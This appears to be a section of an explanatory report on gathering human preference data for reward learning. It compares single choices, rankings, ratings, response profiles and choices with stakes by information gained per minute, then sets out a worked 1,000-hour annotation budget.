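A question is informative if the developer is unsure of the answer but the annotator is not. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, measures this as the entropy of the predicted answer minus the entropy that would remain if the rewards were known. Suppose one reward function predicts that a person will pick A 90% of the time, and another, equally plausible, predicts 10%. The answer provides 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information on average. If both predict 50%, the answer is just as hard to guess but provides no information about which reward function is correct.

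Noise quickly reduces this value. If β is 0.4 times as large, the two predictions become 71% and 29%, and the answer provides only 0.13 bits. A form this noisy is worth using only if people can answer it four times as quickly.

*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides the information expected from an answer by the time the answer takes. The researchers timed people sorting words into positive and negative in three ways, and used simulated annotators to estimate how many questions a classifier would need to reach 75% accuracy.

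| Question | Seconds each | Questions needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most positive or negative of four words and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needed 85% fewer questions than labelling but took only 42% less time, and it was no faster than picking one word from four. Longer rankings did better, and the researchers' method favoured rankings of ten words. Chatbot replies take much longer to read than words, so these times are a poor guide to how long annotating replies would take. People may also make more mistakes in long rankings. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) warns that richer forms of feedback take more mental effort.

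The best form can also depend on how much feedback can be collected. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, found that five demonstrations narrowed down the possible rewards more than five comparisons did, because each demonstration rules out many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them down most. But demonstrations can be tiring. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people who guided a robot arm by hand rated the physical demand at 31.7 on average, compared with 3.8 for a separate group who answered preference questions.

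Choosing better pairs of replies to compare may matter more than choosing a better form of answer. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a language model while collecting choices, and used the reward model's uncertainty to select which replies to compare. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their method matched a standard one that used 200,000. Some of the gain came from updating the models continuously. Another reward model, rather than people, made all the choices. The researchers extrapolate that the gain would reach 1,000-fold with a million choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that developers can also choose whom to ask, since some annotators are more reliable than others.

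### What each form suits

| Form | Most useful for | Main error | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single choice | Covering many different prompts | Weak preferences look the same as disagreement between people | Repeat some questions with the same person |
| Ranking | Comparing several replies to one prompt | Carelessness in the lower places | Ask some of the ranked pairs as single choices |
| Rating | Discarding replies below a standard | Strict and lenient use of the scale | Have annotators rate some of the same replies |
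| Response profile | Seeing how one person's answers change with the situation | Seeing the situations together changes the answers | Ask other people about each situation separately |
| Choice with stakes | Correcting hypothetical answers | Impulse, and a small or unusual sample | Ask people later whether they would choose the same reply |

### A budget of 1,000 hours

Suppose a developer can pay for 1,000 hours of people's time, and that each reply takes roughly a minute to read and each decision another minute. A single choice between two replies then takes 3 minutes. Ranking four replies takes 7, because the annotator has to pick the best, the second best and the third. A profile that compares two replies for three kinds of user takes 5. A choice with stakes takes 6, because people bring their own question and have to use the reply they pick.

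| Purpose | Task | Minutes | Number | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad coverage | Single choices on new pairs | 3 | 7,200 | 360 |
| Broad coverage | Rankings of four replies | 7 | 2,400 | 280 |
| Broad coverage | Profiles for three kinds of user | 5 | 1,440 | 120 |
| Repeated items | Single choices asked again | 3 | 680 | 34 |
| Overlap between forms | One profile, plus the same three questions as single choices | 14 | 240 | 56 |
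| Overlap with stakes | One pair judged with stakes and again without | 9 | 1,000 | 150 |

Each of 40 annotators answers 17 questions twice. If about 80% of the answers match, the overall match rate will be accurate to about 3 percentage points.

Six pairs of replies appear in both forms, and 40 people answer each question in each form. The developer should choose pairs that range from those where the better reply is obvious to those that divide people evenly, because otherwise the developer can't use the answers to distinguish noise from bias. Each person should answer in only one form, so that nobody tries to be consistent across the two. The developer can also compare rankings with single choices at no extra cost by taking some of the 7,200 pairs from the rankings.

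Comparing answers to the same questions with and without stakes is the most expensive check, and it is still fairly weak. With 2,000 answers, the developer has an 80% chance of detecting that a quality such as flattery affects choices differently when there are stakes, if the difference is about 12 percentage points. Smaller differences would probably go unnoticed.

The developer should collect the overlap between forms first, because its results could change the rest of the plan. A profile gives three answers in 5 minutes, so each answer takes a little over half as long as a single choice. For questions like the 90% and 10% example, profiles are a better use of time only if their β is at least 0.65 times that of single choices. If it is lower, the 120 hours for profiles would be better used for 2,400 more single choices, unless the developer needs to know how each person's answers fit together.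 If stakes change which replies people prefer, the developer should move hours from broad coverage to choices with stakes, because more hypothetical answers would repeat the same error.
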